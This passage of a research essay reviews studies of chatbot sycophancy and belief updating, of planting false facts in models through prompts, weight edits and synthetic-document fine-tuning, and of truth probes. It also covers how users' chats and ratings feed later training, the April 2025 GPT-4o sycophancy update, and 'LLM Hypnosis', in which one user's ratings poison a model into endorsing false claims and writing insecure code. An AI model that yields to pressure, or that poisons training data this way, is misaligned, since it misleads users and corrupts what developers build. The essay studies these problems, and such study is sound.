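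*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "unsupported-yielding", giving up a right answer after an objection with no new information, from "rational-updating", correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence. Llama 3.1 8B yielded in 70.5% of cases and updated in 60.7%. When the researchers trained it to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions, its rate of yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after seeing a reference note fell by 53.7 points.

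Training on both goals at once reduced this trade-off without removing it, possibly because the two behaviours share some mechanisms. Shapira and colleagues used only examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 of Llama's eight billion weights, then set them to zero. The model became less sycophantic but also less responsive to reliable sources, while its general abilities hardly changed.

The trade-off may still be avoidable. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B yielded in only 17.1% of cases and updated in 53.7%, not far below Llama's 60.7%. But Ma and colleagues always supplied true evidence, so a model that accepted anything presented as a reference note would have scored well on updating.

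### Updating, preserving and ignoring

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces a test called BeliefTrack, in which the correct response to every message is known exactly. A model has to find a hidden rule about groups of three numbers in one version and the fault in an electrical circuit in the other. After each message, it lists all the rules or faults that still fit the evidence.

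An invented example uses three possible rules: the numbers increase, they add up to more than 10, or they all lie within 5 of one another. The model learns that (3, 8, 1) breaks the hidden rule, which eliminates the second option. It then learns that (−1, 7, 8) fits the rule, which eliminates the third. Only "the numbers increase" remains. What should happen next depends on the message:

- Preserve: the model learns that (4, 5, 6) also fits. This is consistent with its conclusion, so its list should stay the same.
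- Update: a correction states that (3, 8, 1) fits the rule after all. The model should now drop "the numbers increase" and bring back "they add up to more than 10".
- Ignore: someone claims to be an authority and insists on a different rule. Nothing about the numbers has changed, so neither should the list.

Simply agreeing with the last message is least likely to produce the right answer after the correction, because the correction doesn't name that answer. The model has to reconsider the earlier evidence and restore an option it had eliminated.

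Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, did poorly on all three tasks. A prompt explaining how to keep track of the evidence gave mixed results and even raised its failure rate on updating the rules from 60% to 69%. Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = (options in both lists) / (options in either list)

If the correct list contains one rule and the model gives that rule plus a wrong one, the model earns 1/2. The training used only examples of preserving and updating, with no attempts to distract the model. The table shows the failure rates of the version trained on the rules, both on new rules and on circuits, which this training did not include.

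| Task | Rules, before | Rules, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 47.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% | 20.0% |
| Update | 60.0% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 21.4% |
| Ignore | 83.7% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 34.9% |

Across their experiments, training cut failure rates by an average of 70.9%, while scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. A model failed a case if it made the error in any of three attempts, a strict standard similar to the one in the study by Sokol and colleagues. Larger models did better, but GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus still had error rates of 20% to 47% in a smaller trial with distractions.

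The most interesting result is that the model got better at ignoring pressure on the third task without being trained to resist it, apparently because it had learned to work out its answer from the evidence. Teaching a model to do this looks more promising than rewarding it for keeping its answer, but it may not carry over to arguments about tariffs, where nobody can compute the correct list. BeliefTrack also specifies in advance what counts as evidence. It treats an authority's opinion as noise, whereas in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues an adviser's opinion was the evidence.

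### Which changes are changes of mind

A change of answer counts as a change of mind if it happens because of something that bears on whether the answer is true. This excludes Gemma's switches to the answers of an adviser no better than a coin toss. The change doesn't have to be proportionate to the evidence. People often overreact to a good objection, and we still say they changed their minds, perhaps too easily. The new answer can also be wrong, since genuine evidence can be misleading.

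The change should also fit with the rest of what the model does. *DERELAB* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini recognised in 95.4% of cases that new information weakened a conclusion, but gave the correctly revised answer in only 20.3%. It would be odd to say that the model had changed its mind when it acknowledged the evidence but didn't revise its answer correctly. If someone withdraws the evidence, a model should also drop any conclusion that rested on it and keep unrelated ones. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models on repeated revisions and found that they often held on to retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect.

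By this standard, some models do change their minds within a conversation, though often badly. Many concessions probably result from both evidence and pressure, and the transcript won't show how much each contributed.

A researcher could replay the tariff conversation many times in three versions: one with the user's original arguments, one that replaces them with equally friendly insistence, and one that inserts a serious mistake into each argument. If the model changed its answer in 80% of the original replays, 75% of those with insistence and 78% of those with mistakes, the quality of the arguments would have made almost no difference. If the last two figures were instead 20% and 30%, it would be fair to say that the arguments had persuaded that instance of the model.

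Users can run a rough version of this test themselves. Kim and Khashabi suggest opening a new chat and presenting the disagreement as an evaluation. With memory switched off, the user can paste in both positions and the reasons for each, without revealing who holds which, and ask which is better supported. It helps to repeat this a few times with the order reversed. If the model no longer prefers the user's position, it probably conceded earlier more because of the conversation than because of the arguments.

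## Stating a false fact compared with being trained to believe it

When GPT-4o gave in to persuasion and described a flat world under a dome, the transcript alone couldn't show whether anything inside the model had begun to treat the Earth as flat. Researchers study questions like this by planting a false fact in a model, through its context or by changing its weights. They then test how firmly the model sticks to the fact and examine its internal activity.

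### How a truth probe works

For every token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model some statements they know to be true and some they know to be false, record the numbers at the end of each statement, and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups:

log-odds of "true" = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers from the model, w is a list of multipliers and b is a constant. The researchers fit the probe by adjusting w and b, without changing the model's own weights. They can then apply the formula to new statements. A result above zero means that the model's activity on a statement resembles its activity on the true examples.

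A probe is fitted to whatever best separates the examples, so Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it may track some other property that tends to go with truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) mentions common opinion as one candidate.

A probe might also track which answer the model is supposed to give. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions on basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe began to score false answers as true. More likely than Gemma changing its view of sound is that the probe had been tracking the expected answer all along, which is normally also the true one.

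### Three ways to plant a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The researchers class it as "egregious", along with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. More plausible facts included technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and false versions of news events from shortly before or after the end of the model's training data.

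For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then tried three methods of getting the model to accept it:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Local editing: a technique called AlphaEdit changed the specific weights that link a subject to a fact, for instance replacing 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for cakes.
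- Synthetic document fine-tuning: a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The third method resembles pretraining, except that much of the text is written as if bakers use 450°F. The documents for one fact totaled about 20 million tokens.

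### Using a fact and defending it

The first tests checked whether the model used the fact when the question didn't mention it. The researchers asked for software for a smart oven, or for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Both the prompted and the trained models generally reasoned from the false fact, though less reliably when it was egregiously false. Local editing mostly failed, often changing one statement but not the rest of the story.

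A good prompt appeared as effective as training in these tests, but the results differed when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. The researchers warned the model that it had been "finetuned on something false" and asked what it actually believed, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the trained models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

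One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected it. When warned about false training, the trained model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that it had failed. Training on egregiously false claims worked less consistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

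More reasoning made little difference. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on six of the false facts switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

These tests measure how firmly a claim is fixed in a model. Holding out when challenged isn't a sign of good reasoning here, because the claim is false. The tests may also be slightly biased against prompting, because a system prompt is partly an instruction, and a later request to say what the model "actually believes" gives it a reason to stop following that instruction.

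New information can still change what a model says about a false fact it was trained to believe. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models gave up the false fact much more often. A search result supporting the false fact also had a strong effect on the original, untrained model. Detailed text from an apparently authoritative source can shift what a model says in either direction, and it did so far more effectively than pointing out contradictions.

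### What the probes showed

The researchers also fitted truth probes on 200 true and false statements about the categories of real things, such as whether a certain airline is a company. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions about the planted facts, filled in an answer for it, and applied the probe to that answer. They counted a fact as implanted when the probe scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

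Prompting and training both passed this test for most facts, again with the egregious ones as the main exception. This counts against the conclusion in Slocum and colleagues' summary that prompting doesn't truly change a model's underlying beliefs. A prompted model could appear to believe a fact and then abandon it in an argument. When the researchers added the warning about false training and applied the probe again, the readings fell further for prompted facts than for trained ones, which better matches how the models behaved.

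A stricter test examined whether any probe could tell planted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had left alone. They tested each subject with a probe fitted on the other 59, using labels that marked which statements were false. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but failed on planted facts about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about events shortly before. For these, at least, no probe of this kind could distinguish the planted falsehood from genuine knowledge.

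When the stricter probe succeeded, the model didn't necessarily disbelieve the fact. The probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do.

### Playing Darwin

A chatbot often says false things because it is playing a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a part changes what the model treats as true. They used 15 historical personas: ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five invented types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each, they collected 120 false statements the persona would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They also collected 120 false statements on similar topics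 that the persona would have rejected, to check whether playing a part changed the probe's readings for all falsehoods.

They induced the personas in four ways. The two lightest were a system prompt describing the character and a set of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, none of which gave a name. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training first trained the model to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's outlook over its own usual answers, then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character.

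To measure internal change, the researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. In a hypothetical case where false statements average −3 on the original scale and true ones average +3, a false statement that moves from −2.4 to −2.1 has gone 0.3 / 6 = 0.05 of the way from false to true.

To measure how committed the model was to a false claim, the researchers wrote the claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and added, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

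| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the models identified themselves as the character 98.4% of the time but rarely defended the character's false beliefs. Politeness can't fully explain these concessions, even for a modest character like Darwin, because the same models defended 64.9% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted. The models' knowledge of modern science still seemed to affect which claims they defended.

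This doesn't contradict the finding that training can implant a false fact. The 300 training questions were the same for every character and included "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" Answers to these would teach a model to sound like Darwin but give it little practice treating the aether as real. The cake model, by contrast, trained on 40,000 documents about one subject.

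Character training had a larger effect. It made the model defend most of the character's false beliefs and deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

The last row of the table covers emergent misalignment rather than a historical character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues found that after this training, 6% of their Llama model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the leaders responsible moved 0.28 of the way towards "true", while false statements about ordinary facts moved by only 0.01.

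The amount of training doesn't explain the gap between this model and the personas. The researchers trained a model to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace on about 7,000 examples, the same number they used for the misaligned model. It defended 3.3% of her false beliefs, while the misaligned model defended 45.8% of its false claims in the matching test.

The probe figures in the table are less comparable than they look. The 0.124 for character training was measured at layer 30 and is the movement of the falsehoods the character believed minus the movement of those it rejected. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment was measured at layer 56 on a different set of statements, with nothing subtracted. Layer 56 is the better layer for this comparison, because the researchers found that around layer 30 a probe fitted to plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, the figure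 is 0.201 for character training and about −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. So character training comes much closer to emergent misalignment than the table suggests, while persona fine-tuning still has almost no effect.

The 56% also needs careful interpretation, because the misaligned model defended false claims at high rates in every category, including harmless claims, such as K2 being the tallest mountain, whose probe scores had hardly moved. Its training seems to have made it generally less likely to retract false claims. Probe scores and behaviour were more closely connected in the persona models, where the chance of defending a claim rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% at one above.

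### Why the two studies disagree about prompts

Prompts made the standard probes used by Slocum and colleagues classify false statements as true, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting a persona barely changes what the model represents as true. Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B but differed in almost everything else.

| | False-fact experiments | Role-play experiments |
|---|---|---|
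| What the prompt contained | The false fact, with the most convincing support available | The character's identity, period, manner and limits of knowledge |
| What the probe read | An answer in the model's own turn | A statement in the user's turn |
| What counted as a change | The probe's verdicts on the true and false answers both flipped | The score moved towards "true" |

The difference in prompts probably matters most. The cake prompt contains a claim about the world, while the Darwin prompt specifies whom to imitate. The model can predict that Darwin would mention the aether even with no evidence that the aether exists.

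Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model on synthetic documents that were all labelled as false. The labels made little difference to whether the model believed the facts, except for egregious falsehoods. But when they trained a model on chats in which it was instructed to pretend that a fact was true, it didn't believe the fact once the instructions were removed. Training a model to act as if a claim were true seems to keep the claim separate from what the model says in its normal role.

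Where the probe is applied may also matter. The probe that flipped on opposite day was also reading answers in the model's own turn. A model with the cake prompt in its context is likely to answer "450°F", so a probe that partly tracks the expected answer would score that answer as true regardless of what the model "believed" about cakes. A statement in the user's turn partly avoids this problem because the model isn't giving it as an answer.

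Sturgeon and colleagues write that their results don't change significantly when they score statements the way the other study does. If so, the position of the probe can't explain much of the disagreement. But the appendix they cite for this instead describes a check of whether probes fitted to the fine-tuned models match the original probe.

Prompting a persona did have some internal effect. It lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statements, even plain truths, but it lowered them least for the falsehoods the character believed. This happened for all 15 personas. The scores for the character's beliefs therefore rose relative to those for other falsehoods, but the beliefs still did not score as true.

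In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which doesn't depend on a truth probe. It translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words which that activity makes more likely in the output. They put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens. In the ordinary model, these words appeared much more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact. The model seemed to register the claim as false even though it was in the prompt.

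This is evidence against taking the standard probe readings at face value, though the model was much smaller and the prompt stated the fact without arguing for it. The ordinary model also tended not to write as if the fact were true, so the researchers measured its activity on text that another model had written. They got similar results when the model was only reading the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also showed that training can change how much a prompt affects a model. They trained Qwen on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. When they then gave it new false facts, the model trained on 10,000 facts accepted them without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. In the main version they examined with the lens, the words for falsehood no longer stood out. But when a user pushed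 back, the model still gave up these facts more easily than facts it had trained on individually. Because how readily a model accepts claims in its context depends partly on its training, results for one model may not hold for another.

### What a user changes by convincing a model

A user who wins an argument with a chatbot has changed its context, much as a persuasive system prompt does. The model may well use its new position in later work. For example, if it has conceded a point about tariffs, a sales forecast it then writes may assume that the point is correct. This doesn't necessarily show real conviction, since the prompted cake model also used its false claim in later work, then abandoned it when someone argued back.

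The conversation may even change the model's internal activity. After the opposite-day test, Lampinen and colleagues refitted their probe with opposite-day examples to make it track the facts and not just the expected answer. They then gave Gemma two long conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and one in which it comes to describe itself as a god. By the end, the probe's readings had reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same on basic science. A weaker version of this pattern seems to be common. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant text usually changed a model's representations of truth more than random text did.

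Gemma hadn't taken part in either conversation. The researchers had replayed scripts from elsewhere, and that was enough to reverse the readings, so the reversal doesn't show that a user had convinced the model. When they used a script in which two models argued for and against being conscious, the readings swung back and forth. A change that reverses so easily is closer to following a conversation than to reaching a settled view. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role that the conversation suggests. A science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

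A user can check how firmly a chatbot holds its new position by asking it in the same chat to find the errors in that position. If it drops the position at once, the user's arguments had about as much effect as the cake prompt. If it keeps the position, that is weak evidence of a deeper change, because the user's arguments are still in the context. The position might also be correct, in which case the model may have represented it as true before the argument began. The false-fact experiments can't rule this out for tariffs, because they deliberately used false claims.

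Training a model to believe a false fact takes far more text than one conversation contains. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to believe a false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Invented chats worked as well as documents if the model was trained on the user's messages as well as its own replies. A developer could use this method to train a model to hold a particular view on tariffs for every user, and the model would probably defend that view in a new chat without a reminder.

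## How ChatGPT conversations and ratings enter later training

Slocum and colleagues trained false facts into a model using invented chats. OpenAI has many real chats and trains on some of them. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user opts out. A chatbot has no basis for promising that it is updating its answers for everyone, but the conversation containing that promise may later become training data. What a future model would learn from that conversation depends on how OpenAI uses it, which the company has only partly disclosed.

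### From a chat to a new checkpoint

The table lists the stages between a conversation on a personal ChatGPT account and a later model. The middle column is based on OpenAI's help pages and its May 2025 description of how it updates ChatGPT.

| Step | What OpenAI documents | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | It may train on chats from personal accounts and on conversations that users rate | How many of these chats it trains on |
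| User settings | Opting out covers new conversations, and temporary chats don't go into training | How many users opt out |
| Filtering | It takes steps to reduce personal information | How it selects chats, and whether a long argument is likely to pass |
| Use | It has turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward signal | Whether it also trains on the text of users' messages |
| Training | It trains on ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning | How much chats and ratings count compared with other data |
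| Testing | It runs automatic tests, expert trials, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users | What results would stop a release |
| Release | It switches users to the new checkpoint | Which conversations affected that checkpoint |

The most important unknown is what OpenAI does with a chat after selecting it. It could train a model to predict the whole conversation, including the user's messages, much as it does with web pages. It could keep only ChatGPT's replies, perhaps after someone had improved them, as examples to imitate. Or it could discard the replies and use the user's messages as prompts for reinforcement learning.

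The effect of an argument about tariffs would depend on how OpenAI used it in training. If OpenAI trained on the whole conversation, the new model would learn to predict the argument. If OpenAI used the argument only as a practice prompt, the model would learn how to respond to it, and the reward signals would determine whether conceding counted as a good response. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* mentions human demonstrations and comparisons between replies, but it still names GPT-3.5 as the model behind ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current practice.

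This process also takes time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August as the latest date for the training data. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026 with data up to February, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). These gaps are roughly one to three months, whereas Cursor retrains a coding model on user behaviour every few hours. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the newest data included chats, so a conversation might take even longer to reach a model.

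A chat can also influence a later model indirectly. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 on data from users of its products, and it used earlier models, including GPT-5.5, to generate some of GPT-6 Astra's training data. If GPT-5.5 picked up a habit from users, GPT-6 Astra could learn it from text that no user wrote. Opting out keeps a user's new conversations out of training, but it doesn't undo what earlier models have already learned.

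### The rules on opting out

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts and on tasks from Codex, its programming tool, unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets programmers use its models in their own software. These customers can choose to share their data. A personal user can keep a single conversation out of training by using a temporary chat.

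Users who opt out of training could easily miss an exception for ratings. If they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For example, rating the last reply in an hour-long discussion of a family dispute lets OpenAI train on the whole discussion.

Anthropic used to train on a user's chats only if the user had opted in. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* documents that Anthropic reversed this default in 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to decide. After that, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude.

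The new rule covers Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts. If the user agrees to training, Anthropic can train on new chats and on old ones the user resumes, and it keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. It won't use deleted conversations in future training, and it filters or obscures sensitive data. Anthropic says it wants to improve skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning and to detect harmful content more accurately, and it doesn't list adopting users' opinions as an aim.

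Google is more open about the role of people in this process. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some Gemini chats and assess whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful. They also suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve its models. Users can keep future chats out of this by turning off the Keep Activity setting or by using temporary chats, though reviewers may still see chats for safety reasons. These settings also don't stop Google from using anonymised data from chats to improve its services. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

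| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | May train on chats unless the user opts out | May train on chats unless the user turns this off | May train on chats while Keep Activity is on |
| Feedback sent after opting out | May train on the entire conversation | May still process the reported content | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Business customers | No training by default | The 2025 change doesn't apply to them | No training outside the customer's organisation without permission |

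The entry on Google's business customers comes from a separate page on which Google sets out its rules for Workspace, its office software.

Under Google's current rules, a human reviewer could read the tariff conversation. The reviewer would assess Gemini's replies, not settle the dispute about tariffs. If the reviewer thought Gemini's original answer was right, the suggested reply might repeat that answer, and a later model would learn the opposite of what the user intended.

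### What companies must disclose in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the models' training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary doesn't have to cover text that a model only receives as input while in use, unless the model learns from it. This is essentially the distinction between text in a model's context and text used to update its weights.

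In the template, a company must answer yes or no to whether it trained the model on people's interactions with that model, and whether it trained on data from users of its other products or services. If it did the latter, it must describe those products in general terms and tick the kinds of data involved, such as text or images. The European Commission calls this "minimal information". The company doesn't have to disclose how many chats it trained on, or whether it used them as examples, as practice prompts or only for their ratings.

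In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it hadn't trained the model on users' interactions with it, but had used data from other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer might conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on users' prompts. One explanation for the two answers is that OpenAI dated the summary the day before it released GPT-6 Astra, when the public hadn't yet used the model, and that chats with older models count as data from another product.

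But OpenAI gave the same two answers for GPT-5.5 in a summary dated three months after the model's release. OpenAI may have been describing only training before release, or it may count all use of ChatGPT as use of a separate product. Even after answering yes, it says only that it "may use interactions" to train the model, subject to users' settings.

OpenAI isn't unusual in training on user data. In a comparison by Maynard, Meta and xAI also said they do this for Muse Spark and Grok 4.5, while SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, said it doesn't for its model Bielik.

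Compliance has improved from almost nothing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

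The research group behind the January search now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Those grades cover the whole document, not just the part about users.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) mainly criticises vagueness, such as companies writing that they "may" do something, which leaves readers unsure whether they did it. It also objects to summaries that cover a whole family of models, because readers can't tell which data went into which model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for example, covers the entire Gemini 3 Pro family.

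### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The public learned more about how ratings enter training from the sycophantic update to GPT-4o than from any of these disclosures. OpenAI started rolling out the update on 24 April 2025, finished the next day, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI was already using ratings to shape its models. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of what went wrong with the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

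A simple formula shows how an added signal can do this:

R = w · r_main + (1 − w) · r_thumbs

R is the total reward for a reply, r_main is its score on the primary signal, r_thumbs is its score on the signal based on ratings, and w is the weight of the primary signal. OpenAI hasn't published its weights and may combine its signals in a more complicated way.

Suppose a user insists on a false claim about tariffs. To use invented numbers, a reply that agrees might score 0.2 on the primary signal and 0.9 on the ratings signal, while a reply that corrects the user might score 0.8 and 0.5.

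| Weight of the primary signal | Total for agreeing | Total for correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The correction gets a higher reward than agreement when w is above 0.4. When w is below 0.4, training makes agreement more likely, even though the scores for both replies have not changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

The ratings may not be the only cause. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks that changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Suppose the correction leads the agreeing reply by 0.10, and two changes each cut that lead by 0.06. Either change alone leaves the correction ahead by 0.04, but both together put the agreeing reply ahead by 0.02. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and both changes in this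 example would have passed separate tests.

OpenAI described this as an early assessment. It thought the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with the same update trained without the ratings, which would be needed to measure how much they contributed.

The combined update also did well on automatic tests generally, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

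The A/B test was a weak safeguard against sycophancy. Its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people use the model. OpenAI had also trained the update partly to earn good ratings, so if users tend to like agreement, both the training and the test would favor a sycophantic model. The expert testers' doubts were more informative because they didn't depend on what users liked.

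A rating that OpenAI never trains on can still affect which model everyone gets, because ratings from an A/B test help the company decide whether to release a checkpoint.

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to test for sycophancy during its approval process, let behaviour problems block a release, and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It didn't announce that it would stop training on ratings. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target, because someone who enjoys praise for a rash decision today may regret the decision in a month. But a person can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that agrees with their mistakes.

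### What users like and what users argued

A thumbs-up carries at most one bit of information, however long the conversation. It shows that a user liked a reply, but not whether they liked it because it was accurate, clearly written or flattering. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also give one because they didn't like a correct answer.

In the notation used earlier, training on ratings changes p_θ(y | c, x). If a user argues for an hour and then gives the model's concession a thumbs-up, the arguments are part of the context, c. Training on that rating makes a concession more likely when a conversation contains similar arguments, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model would say to someone who hasn't made them.

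In the earlier example, a model answered "yes" 30% of the time in a fresh chat and 80% of the time after an hour of argument. Suppose training on ratings raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.8 in conversations with a long argument and has no effect elsewhere. The model would then answer "yes" 90% of the time after an argument and still 30% of the time in a fresh chat. Training would have made the model easier to persuade without changing its initial answer. It might also give way more readily to a user who argues for "no", contrary to what the first user wanted.

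A model can learn from the argument itself only if the developer acts on its content. For example, a reviewer could read the argument, decide that it was sound and write a better answer to train the next model on. The user would then have convinced the reviewer, whose judgement would reach the model through training.

Alternatively, the developer could train on the text of users' messages. As the false-fact experiments showed, enough repetition can teach a model a claim even if the claim is false. A model trained on users' arguments about tariffs would probably reflect whichever arguments they made most often.

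Ratings, like arguments, can affect which factual claims a model makes. Training on a thumbs-up makes the rated reply more likely, including any claims in it. If the training generalises beyond the original conversation, the model may start making those claims to other people.

### Whether one user could change the model for everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user's ratings can affect what a model says in other conversations. Companies have reason to think one user's ratings don't matter, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 and one person's preferences ought to disappear among everyone else's. To test this assumption, the researchers simulated a malicious user who could only write prompts and rate the replies. They mixed a few hundred of this user's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained a small open model on the mixture.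 The model then became more likely to endorse the user's false claims in new conversations with no trace of the user in them.

The researchers mostly measured this with two-choice questions. After training, the model chose false financial news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. It accepted claims about a made-up animal 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result may reflect only uncertainty about whether the animal was real.

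Adding more ordinary feedback didn't help much. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings did little to counteract the false claim because they were mostly unrelated to it. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

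The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With a realistic amount of malicious feedback, it went back to what it had originally learned about the invented animal and the financial news. Users who rate replies have far less control over a model than the company that trains it. In a preliminary experiment where half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the model gave the false claim in only 16% of its open-ended answers, compared with 93% when the researchers put the false replies directly into the training data, as a developer could.

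Insecure code was easier to encourage. After training, the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model already knew how to write such code, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often. The researchers didn't test opinions, but these may be more like the code than the imaginary animal, because a model that can already argue well both for and against tariffs doesn't need to learn a new fact to start favouring one side.

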